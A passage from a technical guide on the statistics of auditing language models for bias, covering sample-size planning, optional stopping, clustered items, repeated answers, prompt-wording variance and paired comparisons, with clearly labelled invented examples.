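No finite test can show that a bias is absent. A developer who reports "no bias found" after 50 clean items has ruled out only rates above 5.8%. Even an upper limit of 1% may be too high for a widely used model, because if users bring it a million disputes a month, a 1% rate means 10,000 biased verdicts. To make a claim of absence testable, the developer has to name a rate low enough not to matter and collect enough items to show that the true rate is below it.

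Finding no biased answers in the whole set also reveals little about any one kind of item. If the 300 disputes cover ten topics, with 30 disputes each, the upper limit on the bias rate for a single topic is 9.5%. The model could favour askers in one in twelve disputes about money, and the audit might miss it. A grader that misses some biased answers increases the number of items needed.

Good models will also often fail a test this strict. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the claimed limit of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no biased answers in 2,995 items is only 22%. If the true rate is 0.01%, the chance is 74%. Allowing one biased answer raises the number of items needed to support the same claim to 4,742, but gives a good model a better chance of passing.

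### Planning from a pilot

Every formula so far except the zero-error bound needs an expected rate, which usually comes from a pilot, a small trial run before the main audit. Because the pilot's estimate may be too low or too high by chance, it is safer to compute its confidence interval and plan for whichever end requires more items.

Suppose the invented audit of 200 disputes is the pilot for a larger one. For a half-width of 3 points, the pessimistic end of the pilot's interval is the upper limit, 17.2%, because rates nearer 50% need more items. The formula then gives about 610 items instead of 451. For a relative margin of 25%, the pessimistic end is the lower limit, 8.2%, because rarer errors need more items. The formula then gives about 690.

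When the pilot contains few biased answers, its confidence interval can be so wide that the planned sample size is mostly guesswork. With 1 biased answer in 50, reaching ±1 point takes 753 items at the estimated rate of 2%, but about 3,600 at the upper Wilson limit of 10.5%. If the pilot finds no biased answers, the formula gives a sample size of zero, though the upper limit of the two-sided interval is 7.1%. Even at a true rate of 5%, 28% of 50-item pilots find one biased answer or none. An auditor who took 2% from such a pilot and tested 753 items would get a half-width of about 1.6 points instead of 1. It is usually better to extend the pilot, or to plan for a rate taken from audits of similar models.

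Researchers can also use pilots to fix problems in the prompt or the scoring rule, but the items used for this should not count toward the final rate. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, says that using the same items for tuning and for final results is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best performance out of a model. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported evaluation, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages.

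That split makes a bias audit's estimate less precise. With 1,000 items and a rate of 12%, reporting on 250 of them gives a half-width of 4 percentage points, compared with 2 for the full set. The guidance is mainly about capability tests, where evaluators may adjust a prompt many times. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats ordinary users has less to tune and can keep most of the items for the final estimate.

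### Stopping when the result looks good

A 95% interval has 95% coverage only if the number of items does not depend on the results. Running items in batches without a planned total, and stopping once the interval supports the desired conclusion, violates this condition.

Extending a zero-error test after seeing its result raises the risk of a false claim. Suppose a developer tests 2,995 items and finds one biased answer. The upper limit for one biased answer falls below 0.1% at 4,742 items, so the developer tests 1,747 more, finds no further bias, and reports a rate below 0.1%. Either sample size would have been valid if the developer had committed to it in advance. But under this procedure, a model whose rate is exactly 0.1% can pass in two ways. It has a 5.0% chance of no biased answers in the first run, and a further 15.0% × 17.4% = 2.6% chance of one biased answer followed by none in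 the extension. The total risk of a false claim is therefore 7.6%, about one and a half times the 5% the developer reports.

Checking the interval more often makes it more likely that the audit will stop on one that excludes the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 10% and an auditor checks the 95% interval after every 100 items, up to 1,000, stopping as soon as it excludes 10%. Under the normal approximation, about 19% of such audits end with an interval that excludes the true rate, so coverage is 81%. The share is 14% with five equally spaced looks and 25% with twenty. Each look adds to the risk, but the risks do not simply add up because the looks share data. An auditor who kept checking indefinitely would eventually exclude the true rate. If the auditor stops early only when the interval lies below 10%, the risk of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 10% rises from 2.5% with one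 look to about 10% with ten.

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough does less harm in a large audit. It can still give a misleading rate when biased answers are rare, because a batch that happens to contain few of them also produces a narrow interval. With the Wald formula, a first batch with no biased answers would end the audit immediately.

### Fixed plans

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of items in advance, publish it, and report the result whatever it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice to preregister in this way, documenting and approving the experiments, and even drafting the report, before starting to set up the model for testing.

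A fixed plan can include early looks at the results if the auditor uses wider intervals. With ten planned looks, a 99.5% interval at each one limits the risk that any of them misses the true rate to 10 × 0.5% = 5%. These intervals are about 43% wider than 95% intervals, so the auditor needs roughly twice as many items to get the same width.

An evaluator can plan all the runs in advance and still run some items more often than others. In one design by Cheng, Du and colleagues, the evaluator has 880 coding tasks, five planned runs of each, and a budget of 1,100 outputs. The evaluator runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, choosing all the runs before seeing any outcome. If the repeated runs mostly agree, the unobserved runs are probably similar, and the interval can be narrower. On a coding benchmark, this design reduced the interval's width by a median of 30.6% compared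 with sampling at random from all the planned runs. The interval is for the score on the 4,400 planned runs, so an auditor cannot use it for a claim about new items.

### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

An auditor who wants to check results as they arrive and stop at any time needs a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each item, with at least a 95% probability that *all* of them contain the true rate. The guarantee therefore holds for whichever interval the auditor stops at.

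One way to build a confidence sequence is through imaginary bets. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) uses it to estimate what fraction of a set of financial records is misstated. For a bias audit, the steps would be:

1. For every candidate rate *m* between 0 and 1, start a separate game with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each item, choose a stake λ using only the earlier results. After the answer, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(*X* − *m*), where *X* is 1 for a biased answer and 0 otherwise. The stake must be small enough that wealth never becomes negative.
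3. Rule out *m* once the wealth in its game reaches 20. The candidates that remain form the interval.

If the true rate is *m*, then *X* − *m* averages zero, and no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The audit therefore has at least a 95% probability of never ruling out the true rate, however often the auditor checks the results.

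Suppose an auditor wants to show that a rate is below 10% and suspects it is about 5%. A suitable bet against 10% multiplies wealth by 0.95/0.90 = 1.056 after an unbiased answer and by 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 after a biased one. The bet breaks even on average at a true rate of 10%, since 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and loses money on average at any higher rate. After 100 items with 3 biased answers, the wealth is 23.7 and the auditor can stop. With 4 biased answers it is 11.2, and the audit must continue. A test with the sample size fixed at 100 items would have allowed 4, because a model with a 10% rate gives 4 or fewer only 2.4% of the time. The betting method is stricter at 100 items because it lets the auditor stop early.

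The rule of three is the special case in which the auditor stakes all the wealth on each answer being unbiased. Each unbiased answer then multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − *m*), so after *n* of them it reaches 20 when (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05. A single biased answer reduces the wealth to zero, and the auditor can never recover, so practical strategies stake only part of it.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) applied this approach to fairness audits. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extended it to several streams of data, using an algorithm that sets each stake from previous outcomes and keeps it between −1/2 and 1/2. The paper cites an earlier proof that the expected number of observations a single test needs to detect a real effect of size Δ grows no faster than (1/Δ²) ln(1/(αΔ²)), where α is the permitted risk of a false alarm. Halving the effect slightly more than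 quadruples this bound, much as halving *d* quadruples the fixed sample size.

Even with a confidence sequence, an audit that stops when the bias rate looks low tends to underestimate that rate, so the auditor should report the interval along with the point estimate. The items must also arrive in random order. If all the easy disputes come first, the auditor may stop before the model reaches the hard ones.

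### Official guidance and current practice

Government guidance so far gives principles for choosing a sample size but few numbers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use power analysis where possible and to balance power against cost, but sets no minimum number of items. Its document excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most bias audits are tests of this kind, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

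The US equivalent is NIST's AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for automated benchmark evaluations. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors with benchmark scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026. No final version appears to have been published, since the International Network's July 2026 guidance links to the draft and NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December.

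Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement because repeats show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time, and they used five runs per task in their own work. For estimating a single rate in a wider population of items, though, adding new items is more useful than repeating old ones. For the hypothetical model that has a 60% chance of a biased answer on one item in five, 1,000 answers give a standard error of 1.0 point if each answers a different item, and 1.8 points if the auditor collects five answers to each of 200 items.

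Published tests vary widely in size. Cheng, Yu and colleagues used 2,000 posts to study sycophancy, and Klem and Peters used 1,000 conflicts. If the items are independent, those samples give margins of about ±2 and ±3 points for a rate near 50%. Rao and Jaggi's *BudgetBench* (2026) compared ways of fitting a model's working memory into a limited space, in runs of 50, 89 and 500 items. For a single rate near 50%, those sizes give margins of about ±14, ±10 and ±4 points. Rao and Jaggi call their experiments pilot studies, decline to rank the methods, and leave open whether the limited memory performs better or worse than giving the model the full text.

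## Related items, repeated answers and prompt wording

The sample sizes so far assume unrelated items with one answer each, but many large tests don't meet this assumption. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a passage that is hard for a model is likely to lead to several wrong answers. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error of a DROP score was 3.05 times as large as the usual formula gives. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 9,622/3.05², or roughly 1,030, unrelated ones.

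A bias audit has the same problem if its items are variants of a few stories, if each item is repeated many times, or if every item uses the same prompt wording. In one of the hypothetical designs below, 10,000 answers estimate the bias rate no more precisely than 113 answers to unrelated items would.

### The design effect

A cluster is a group of items built from one source. Suppose the 200 disputes in the invented audit consist of 40 stories, each written in five variants with different names, places and sums of money. A model that sides with the asker in one variant of a story will often do so in the others, so a fifth variant adds less information than a new story would.

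The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the results within a cluster agree. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, and it also equals the correlation between the scores of two items from the same cluster. Let σ² be the variance of a single score and *m* the number of items in each cluster. The total score of one cluster has variance *m*σ² from the items themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of items. The *n*/*m* clusters are independent, so their variances add up, and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the estimated rate:

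Var(p̂) = (*n*/*m*) × [*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²]/*n*² = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the items were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The extra factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect. It is 1 if the items in a cluster are uncorrelated and *m* if they always agree, in which case each story counts as a single item.

With ρ = 0.3, the invented audit has a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Its 200 disputes therefore provide as much information as about 91 unrelated ones (200/2.2). The standard error rises from 2.3 to 3.4 points, and the Wilson interval widens from 8.2%–17.2% to 6.8%–20.3%. A margin of ±3 points requires about 992 items instead of 451.

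Adding stories narrows the margin of error much more than adding variants of each story. For a margin of ±3 points, the auditor needs about 293 stories with two variants each, 198 with five or 151 with twenty. Even with unlimited variants, the auditor would still need about 135 stories.

The value of ρ differs widely between tests. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and Miller's standard errors for it imply a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. For RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the design effect is about 1.2 and ρ is below 0.1. Because ρ describes a model's scores, it can also differ between two models on the same items. An auditor can estimate ρ from a pilot, which should include all the variants of each story it uses. If clusters differ in size, *m* in the formula becomes the size-weighted average, Σ*m*²/*n*.

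Clustering matters only for claims about the wider population of disputes, because repeating the audit on the same 200 disputes would use the same 40 stories.

### The clustered standard error

The design effect is useful for planning, when the auditor has to assume a value of ρ. After the audit, the clustered standard error takes the correlation from the results themselves. Miller borrows the formula from the social sciences:

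SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − p̂)(*s*ⱼ − p̂))

SE is the ordinary standard error, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two different items, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of items from the same cluster. A pair adds to the sum when both scores lie on the same side of the average. The calculation is simpler in this equivalent form:

1. Subtract the overall rate from every score. At a rate of 12%, a biased answer becomes 0.88 and any other answer becomes −0.12.
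2. Add up these deviations within each story. A story with *k* biased variants out of five has a total of *k* − 0.6.
3. Square the totals and add them up across stories.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

Suppose 25 of the 40 invented stories have no biased answers, 12 have one and three have four, for a total of 24. The mean is 0.6 biased answers per story, and the squared deviations from it sum to 25 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.16 + 3 × 11.56 = 45.6. The standard error is therefore √45.6/200, or 3.4 points. This is 1.47 times the ordinary standard error, which corresponds to a design effect of 2.16 and a ρ of 0.29.

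Three stories account for three-quarters of the 45.6. If the auditor had drawn a story with no biased variants in place of one of them, the estimated rate would have been 10% and the standard error 2.9 points. So the clustered interval, like the Wald interval, is too narrow when the sample underestimates the bias rate. This problem is worst with few clusters. If the variants of a story always agreed, an audit of six stories with a true rate of 12% would have a 46% chance of finding no bias and producing an interval of zero width.

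Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with 10, 30, 100 or 300 questions grouped into 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters. In the smaller tests, intervals from the clustered standard error covered the true rate too rarely, and resampling whole clusters did not fix this. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

That model gives each story its own bias rate, which varies around the overall rate. Software fits it by drawing thousands of candidate values for the overall rate and for the amount of variation between stories. It weights each candidate by how probable it makes the observed counts, then takes the middle 95% of the weighted overall rates. This method had an advantage in the simulation because the data came from the distributions the model assumes. Answers within a simulated cluster, with an average ρ of about 0.6, were also more alike than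 answers within an invented story, so the clustered formula would probably do better in the invented audit than in the simulation.

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method for clustered yes/no data, but two standard adjustments help. The first treats the 40 story averages as 40 observations and uses Student's t distribution, which has a larger multiplier for small samples. This widens the invented audit's interval from ±6.6 to ±6.9 points, and it would widen an interval from six stories by 44%. The second is better when few or no stories show the bias. It divides both the number of biased answers and the total by the design effect, using a ρ from earlier data, and then computes a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval. With fewer than about 20 stories, no method can make up for the small sample, but the Bayesian model seems the better choice.

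### Repeated answers

Repeats reduce only prediction noise, the part of the variance that comes from the model answering the same item differently. With *n* unrelated items and *K* answers to each,

Var(p̂) = (data variance + prediction variance/*K*)/*n*

Suppose the invented audit's total variance of 0.1056 consists of a data variance of 0.060 and a prediction variance of 0.0456. With 1,000 answers in total, asking 200 items five times each gives a standard error of √((0.060 + 0.0456/5)/200), or 1.9 points. Asking 1,000 items once each gives √(0.1056/1,000), or 1.0 points. Even unlimited repeats of the 200 items would not reduce the standard error below 1.7 points.

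The design effect gives the same result, because the answers to one item also form a cluster. Their intraclass correlation is the data variance divided by the total variance, 0.060/0.1056 = 0.57. With five answers per item, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.57 = 3.3, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 306 independent ones. An interval calculated as if all 1,000 were independent would be about 45% too narrow.

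Repeats help even less when the items are variants of a few stories. With ρ = 0.3, differences between stories make up 0.0317 of the variance, and differences between variants of the same story make up the remaining 0.0283 of the data variance. For 40 stories with five variants each,

Var(p̂) = 0.0317/40 + 0.0283/200 + 0.0456/(200*K*)

Only the last term shrinks with repeats, and it is already smaller than the first when *K* = 1.

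| Invented design | Answers | Standard error | Equivalent number of unrelated items asked once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 stories, 5 variants, 1 answer each | 200 | 3.4 points | 91 |
| 40 stories, 5 variants, 50 answers each | 10,000 | 3.1 points | 113 |
| 200 unrelated items, 1 answer each | 200 | 2.3 points | 200 |
| 200 unrelated items, 5 answers each | 1,000 | 1.9 points | 306 |
| 200 unrelated items, 50 answers each | 10,000 | 1.7 points | 347 |
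| 1,000 unrelated items, 1 answer each | 1,000 | 1.0 points | 1,000 |

To analyse repeated answers, the auditor first averages them into one score per item, then applies the clustered formula to those scores.

### The best number of repeats

The comparison so far counts only answers, but a realistic dispute may cost far more to write and check than an extra answer costs to collect. Let each item cost *a* and each answer, including grading, cost *b*. A budget *B* then buys *n* = *B*/(*a* + *Kb*) items. With *D* for the data variance and *P* for the prediction variance,

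Var(p̂) = (*D* + *P*/*K*)(*a* + *Kb*)/*B*

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *K*. One of them, *DbK*, grows with each repeat, and the other, *Pa*/*K*, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*K* = √((*a*/*b*) × (*P*/*D*))

If an item costs no more than an answer, the invented variances give a *K* of at most √0.76, which is below one, so one answer per item is best. If an item costs $10 and an answer 10 cents, *K* is √76, or about nine. A budget of $2,000 then buys 183 items with nine answers each, for a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.3 points for 198 items with one answer each. Anything from 5 to 20 answers per item also gives about 1.9 points, but at 50 answers the standard error rises to 2.1 points.

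The same reasoning applies to variants. If a new story costs ten times as much as another variant, the best number of variants per story is √(10 × (1 − ρ)/ρ). For ρ = 0.3 this is 4.8, so five variants per story is sensible.

When an auditor cannot add items to a test, repeats are the only way to gain precision. Miller advises increasing *K*, the number of answers per question, until the prediction variance divided by *K* is small compared with the data variance. In Miller's example, the chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

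Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is not a substitute for repeats. Miller points out that it can turn prediction noise into data noise and also change the bias rate. The earlier hypothetical model, with a 60% chance of a biased verdict on one dispute in five, has a bias rate of 12%, but the rate would rise to 20% if the temperature were lowered until the model always gave its most probable verdict. When the model answers with a single word, without reasoning first, the auditor can instead read off the probability of each verdict, which removes prediction noise without changing the rate.

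### Measurements of the two kinds of noise

The best number of repeats depends on the ratio of prediction variance to data variance. Wang measured both across many tests, using more than 100,000 pairs of models, and found that for the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, prediction variance is typically larger than data variance. Models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the data variance cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, while the prediction variance of both models remains.

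On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the standard error of the difference between two typical models was about 6 points if the analysis didn't account for both models answering the same questions. Either comparing the models question by question or averaging many answers to each question reduced it to about 4 points, and doing both reduced it to 1 or 2.

An audit of a single model has no second score to cancel the data noise. Wang found that success rates on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, where *p* is the model's average score. That distribution has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which is half the total variance of a yes/no score, so the two kinds of noise are equal and unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by only 29%. For a rate of 12%, each kind would have a variance of 0.0528, not far from the invented values. In more accurate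 models, the success rates were closer to 0% and 100%, which makes repeats even less useful.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and biased verdicts may be more repeatable. In the repeated chat-site tests by Klem and Peters, models usually received the same classification every time, which suggests that data noise dominates. An auditor can check this with a pilot that asks each item at least twice:

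1. For each item, let *q* be the share of its *K* answers that are biased, and calculate *q*(1 − *q*) × *K*/(*K* − 1). The average over items estimates the prediction variance.
2. Calculate the variance of *q* across items and subtract the estimated prediction variance divided by *K*. The result estimates the data variance.

Without the subtraction, leftover prediction noise would count as data noise. In Wang's comparisons of two models on a maths test, with five answers per question, omitting the subtraction made the estimated data variance wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Another common shortcut is to run the whole test several times and measure how much the overall score varies, but this discards most of the information. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five runs, the resulting estimate had about 500 times the variance of the item-by-item estimate.

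### Repeats for a fixed set of items

Repeats are more valuable when the claim is only about the items in the test, because the only noise is then prediction noise. Cheng, Du and colleagues show that some repeats are necessary even when a single run would give an accurate score. Suppose an evaluator plans five runs of every task but observes only one run of each. If each task always gives the same result, the observed score is correct. But tasks whose results vary from run to run could have produced the same observations with a different overall score. A valid interval must cover both possibilities, so it stays wide. Repeating some tasks shows how often the results disagree.

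In the coding test described earlier, repeating a random 220 of the 880 tasks gave most of the benefit, and produced a narrower interval than the same number of randomly chosen runs for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median advantage was about 3% when 15 tasks were repeated, about 31% with 220, and about 32% with all 880.

On longer runs, the method rarely produced a narrower interval. It did so in 6 of 144 conditions for tasks of up to two agent episodes, and in 27 of 528 for runs of up to 1,000 responses. A bias audit is more like the coding test than like these runs, because a verdict on a dispute is a single answer.

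### Prompt wording as a source of variance

A wording that every item shares acts like a cluster containing the whole test. If it raises the bias rate by four points, neither more items nor more repeats will reveal the shift. Suppose the bias rate varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. An audit of 1,000 unrelated disputes in one wording then estimates the average over wordings with a standard error of √(1.0² + 3²), or 3.2 points, whereas the usual formula would give 1.0. Using ten wordings, each for a tenth of the disputes, reduces the standard error to √(1.0² + 3²/10), or 1.4 points.

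Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured the effect of wording with 200 stereotype statements and eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used five equivalent wordings to ask whether the model agreed with each statement, avoiding words such as "true" or "acceptable" that would have changed the question. When they compared three wordings at a time, the answer changed for 10.5% of the model–statement pairs, compared with 6.3% when they sent an identical prompt three times, so rewording added to the ordinary variation between repeats. Depending on the model, the overall bias rate was 5 to 14 points higher with the wording that gave the highest rate than with the one that gave the lowest.

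Gan and colleagues then tested how best to allocate 200 answers per model. They simulated 10,000 audits of each design and compared the results with each model's average over 360 prompt templates. The templates were grouped into 18 conditions that differed in task, the model's assigned role, perspective and tone.

| Use of the 200 answers | Average error | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
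| One template for all 200 statements | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Four conditions | 6.28 points | 12.1% |
| Nine conditions | 3.80 points | 8.1% |
| All 18 conditions, weighted equally | 1.75 points | 5.5% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 points | 4.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from using many templates, and choosing them at random worked about as well as balancing them carefully. Auditors can get this benefit without collecting more answers if they draw a random template for each item. The 10.63-point figure overstates the effect of wording alone, because the conditions also differed in task, role and tone. The reference also gives every condition equal weight, regardless of how often real users write that kind of prompt. If a product always uses the same prompt, the auditor should test that prompt.

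Averaging over templates also helps to show how much evidence a huge audit contains. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 models. They inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into about 1,000 sentence templates per task and had the models classify each sentence. Each sentence contained enough evidence to settle the right label whatever the name. They reduced the results to one score per name:

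1. For each name in each template, they calculated the average label value from the model's label probabilities, with higher values for more favourable labels.
2. Within each template, they subtracted the average over all names and divided by the standard deviation, so that a sentence with an unusually favourable label did not affect the comparison.
3. They averaged the results over templates, then over tasks.

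The audit included 984 politicians, so a comparison of left-wing and right-wing politicians based on these scores has at most 984 observations, even though the scores were computed from hundreds of millions of data points. Adding templates makes each politician's score more precise but doesn't increase the number of politicians. The scores are also relative. They show that models treated right-wing politicians less favourably than left-wing ones on average, but they don't measure how often a model mislabels a sentence, which would be a bias rate.

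### Disagreement between bias tests

A confidence interval describes how the rate might differ with other items of the same kind. It does not cover the choice of test, and that choice can change which model looks more biased. Gan and colleagues converted their 200 statements into four task formats modelled on well-known bias tests. Nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order between formats at least once. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but for five pairs, the 95% intervals for the difference between the two models lay on opposite sides of zero in different formats, which is hard to explain by sampling noise.

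In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) compared three methods that differ more fundamentally: a multiple-choice test called BBQ, ratings by another language model, and a measure of how the sentiment of a model's text changes with the group it describes. They ranked five older models with each method. For nationality bias, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second in the ratings and third on sentiment.

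The methods may disagree partly because BBQ can mark a cautious answer as wrong, whereas the other methods tend to reward caution. In one BBQ item, a British friend is rude to guests at a party, and the question is who is a rude guest. Llama replied that the question was not answerable, which BBQ marks as wrong. The comparison covers only five models and gives no intervals around the scores, so some of the disagreement could be chance. One of the five models was also the judge that rated the answers, including its own.

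These tests may not predict bias in ordinary use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three artificial tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. Across seven models, the least biased model on an artificial test was also the least biased on a realistic task no more often than expected by chance. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, so a bedtime-story test would not have predicted bias in the language exercises either. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest correlation, and all of them are now old.

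Results from artificial text may carry over to real text when the task is the same. Elbouanani and colleagues compared scores from their generated sentences with scores from real news articles, social media posts and financial texts, and found strong correlations, mostly above 0.8. Their model did the same kind of classification on both sets of texts, whereas Lum and colleagues compared different tasks. An auditor may therefore be able to use generated disputes to estimate how a model judges real ones, but the resulting rate would be weak evidence about bias when the same model drafts a reference letter or summarises a complaint.

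## Comparing matched versions and groups

An auditor can test whether a model favours men over women by giving it each dispute twice, with only the asker's gender changed. This comparison is much more precise than comparing bias rates between disputes collected from men and disputes collected from women. It also avoids the problem that men and women may bring different disputes. If the men's disputes are harder to judge, the model will make more errors on them even if gender has no effect on its judgments.

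Suppose an auditor writes 500 unrelated disputes in which the evidence is against the asker. The auditor gives each one to the model in two separate conversations, once with a man asking and once with a woman. In this invented example, the model sides with the man in 120 disputes (24%) and with the woman in 100 (20%). The two conversations about each dispute form a matched pair, and the pairs divide as follows.

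| | Sides with the woman | Does not side with the woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the man | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Does not side with the man | 20 | 360 | 380 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The two versions receive different verdicts in 60 pairs, which are called discordant. The man does better in 40 of them and the woman in 20, so the gap is (40 − 20)/500, or 4 percentage points.

### Why pairing helps

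Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the man's version draws the biased answer, *c* the number in which only the woman's does, and *n* the number of pairs. Score each pair +1, −1 or 0 accordingly. The gap is the average of these scores, and its standard error is

√([(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*) = √((0.12 − 0.0016)/500) = 1.5 points

The 95% interval for the gap is therefore 4 ± 3.0, or about 1 to 7 points. Had the same two rates come from 500 disputes told by men and 500 different disputes told by women, the variances of the two rates would add up:

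√(0.24 × 0.76/500 + 0.20 × 0.80/500) = 2.6 points

That interval runs from −1.1 to 9.1 points, so the auditor could not rule out that the model treats men and women alike.

Pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference because the two verdicts on one dispute tend to agree. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, here 0.1824 + 0.1600 − 2 × 0.112 = 0.1184. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 1,450 disputes of each kind for the same precision. Randomly choosing which version of each dispute to use would make the groups comparable but would not reduce the variance.

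The swap has to change only the attribute being tested, which is harder than it sounds. If the asker is a man quarrelling with his wife, changing only his gender turns a mixed-sex couple into a same-sex one. Changing the wife to a husband as well keeps the couple mixed-sex, but then the other party's gender also differs between versions. Pairing also does not correct for a grader that favours one version.

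### McNemar's test and the Bonett-Price interval

If gender made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test compares the observed split with that expectation and ignores the 440 pairs whose verdicts agree. Its large-sample form is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 20²/60 = 6.67

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.0098, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if gender had no effect. With few discordant pairs, the auditor should use the binomial distribution instead. The probability that 60 fair coin tosses split 40 to 20 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.0135. Like the Clopper-Pearson interval, this exact test is conservative. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed count, here 0.0036, giving a p-value of 0.0099.

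McNemar's test gives no range for the size of the gap. The interval calculated above does, but it is a Wald interval, so it has zero width if no pair is discordant. In 2012 Bonett and Price proposed a simple repair, which adds one pair to each discordant count and two to the total:

*p*₁ = (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2), *p*₂ = (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± *z* √([*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²]/(*n* + 2))

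For the invented comparison, *p*₁ is 41/502 and *p*₂ is 21/502, so the interval is 0.9 to 7.0 points. If there were 50 pairs and no disagreements, the interval would be −5.3 to 5.3 points.

Arawjo tested 95% intervals for paired yes/no data on simulated samples of 15 to 100 pairs, including some in which nearly all disagreements went one way.

| Interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width |
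|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 points |
| Bayesian model for pairs | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 points |
| May-Johnson, modified | 96.2% | 80.0% | 21.4 points |
| Wald, treating the pairs as separate groups | 91.7% | 15.0% | 28.3 points |
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 points |

The modified May-Johnson interval had the best combination of width and coverage on average, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage could drop to 80%. Bonett-Price is the safer default, although it is somewhat too wide. The bootstrap has the same weakness here as for a single rate.

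For p-values, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test. In simulated comparisons with no real difference, its false positive rate averaged 1.9% and reached 7.7% in the worst case, against a nominal 5%. It detected 33% of real differences, compared with 28% for the exact test. Both detection rates are low because the samples were small.

These methods assume that the pairs are unrelated to each other. If the 500 disputes were variants of 100 stories, the auditor would apply the clustered standard error to the pair scores of +1, −1 and 0. The same approach works when the model answers each version several times, but each pair's score is then the difference between the average results for its two versions.

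### The direction of disagreement

The size of the gap depends on how often the verdict changes and on how one-sided the changes are. The *direction of disagreement* measures only the second:

(*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*)

The direction runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when equally many verdicts change each way. In the invented comparison it is 20/60 = 0.33, meaning two-thirds of the changes favour the man. Multiplying the direction by the flip rate, the share of pairs that are discordant, gives the gap, which here is 12% × 0.33 = 4 points. Any single-rate interval for *b*/(*b* + *c*) can be converted into an interval for the direction. The Wilson interval for 40 out of 60 is 54% to 77%, so the direction lies between 0.08 and 0.55.

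A high flip rate is therefore not evidence of bias toward either side. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. They varied the story's language separately from the language the model had to reason in. On 847 dilemmas from Reddit, changing only the story's language reversed 12% to 28% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 18% on average. But the change had no significant net effect on how harshly the models judged, either on these dilemmas or on 1,048 adapted from a Chinese dataset.

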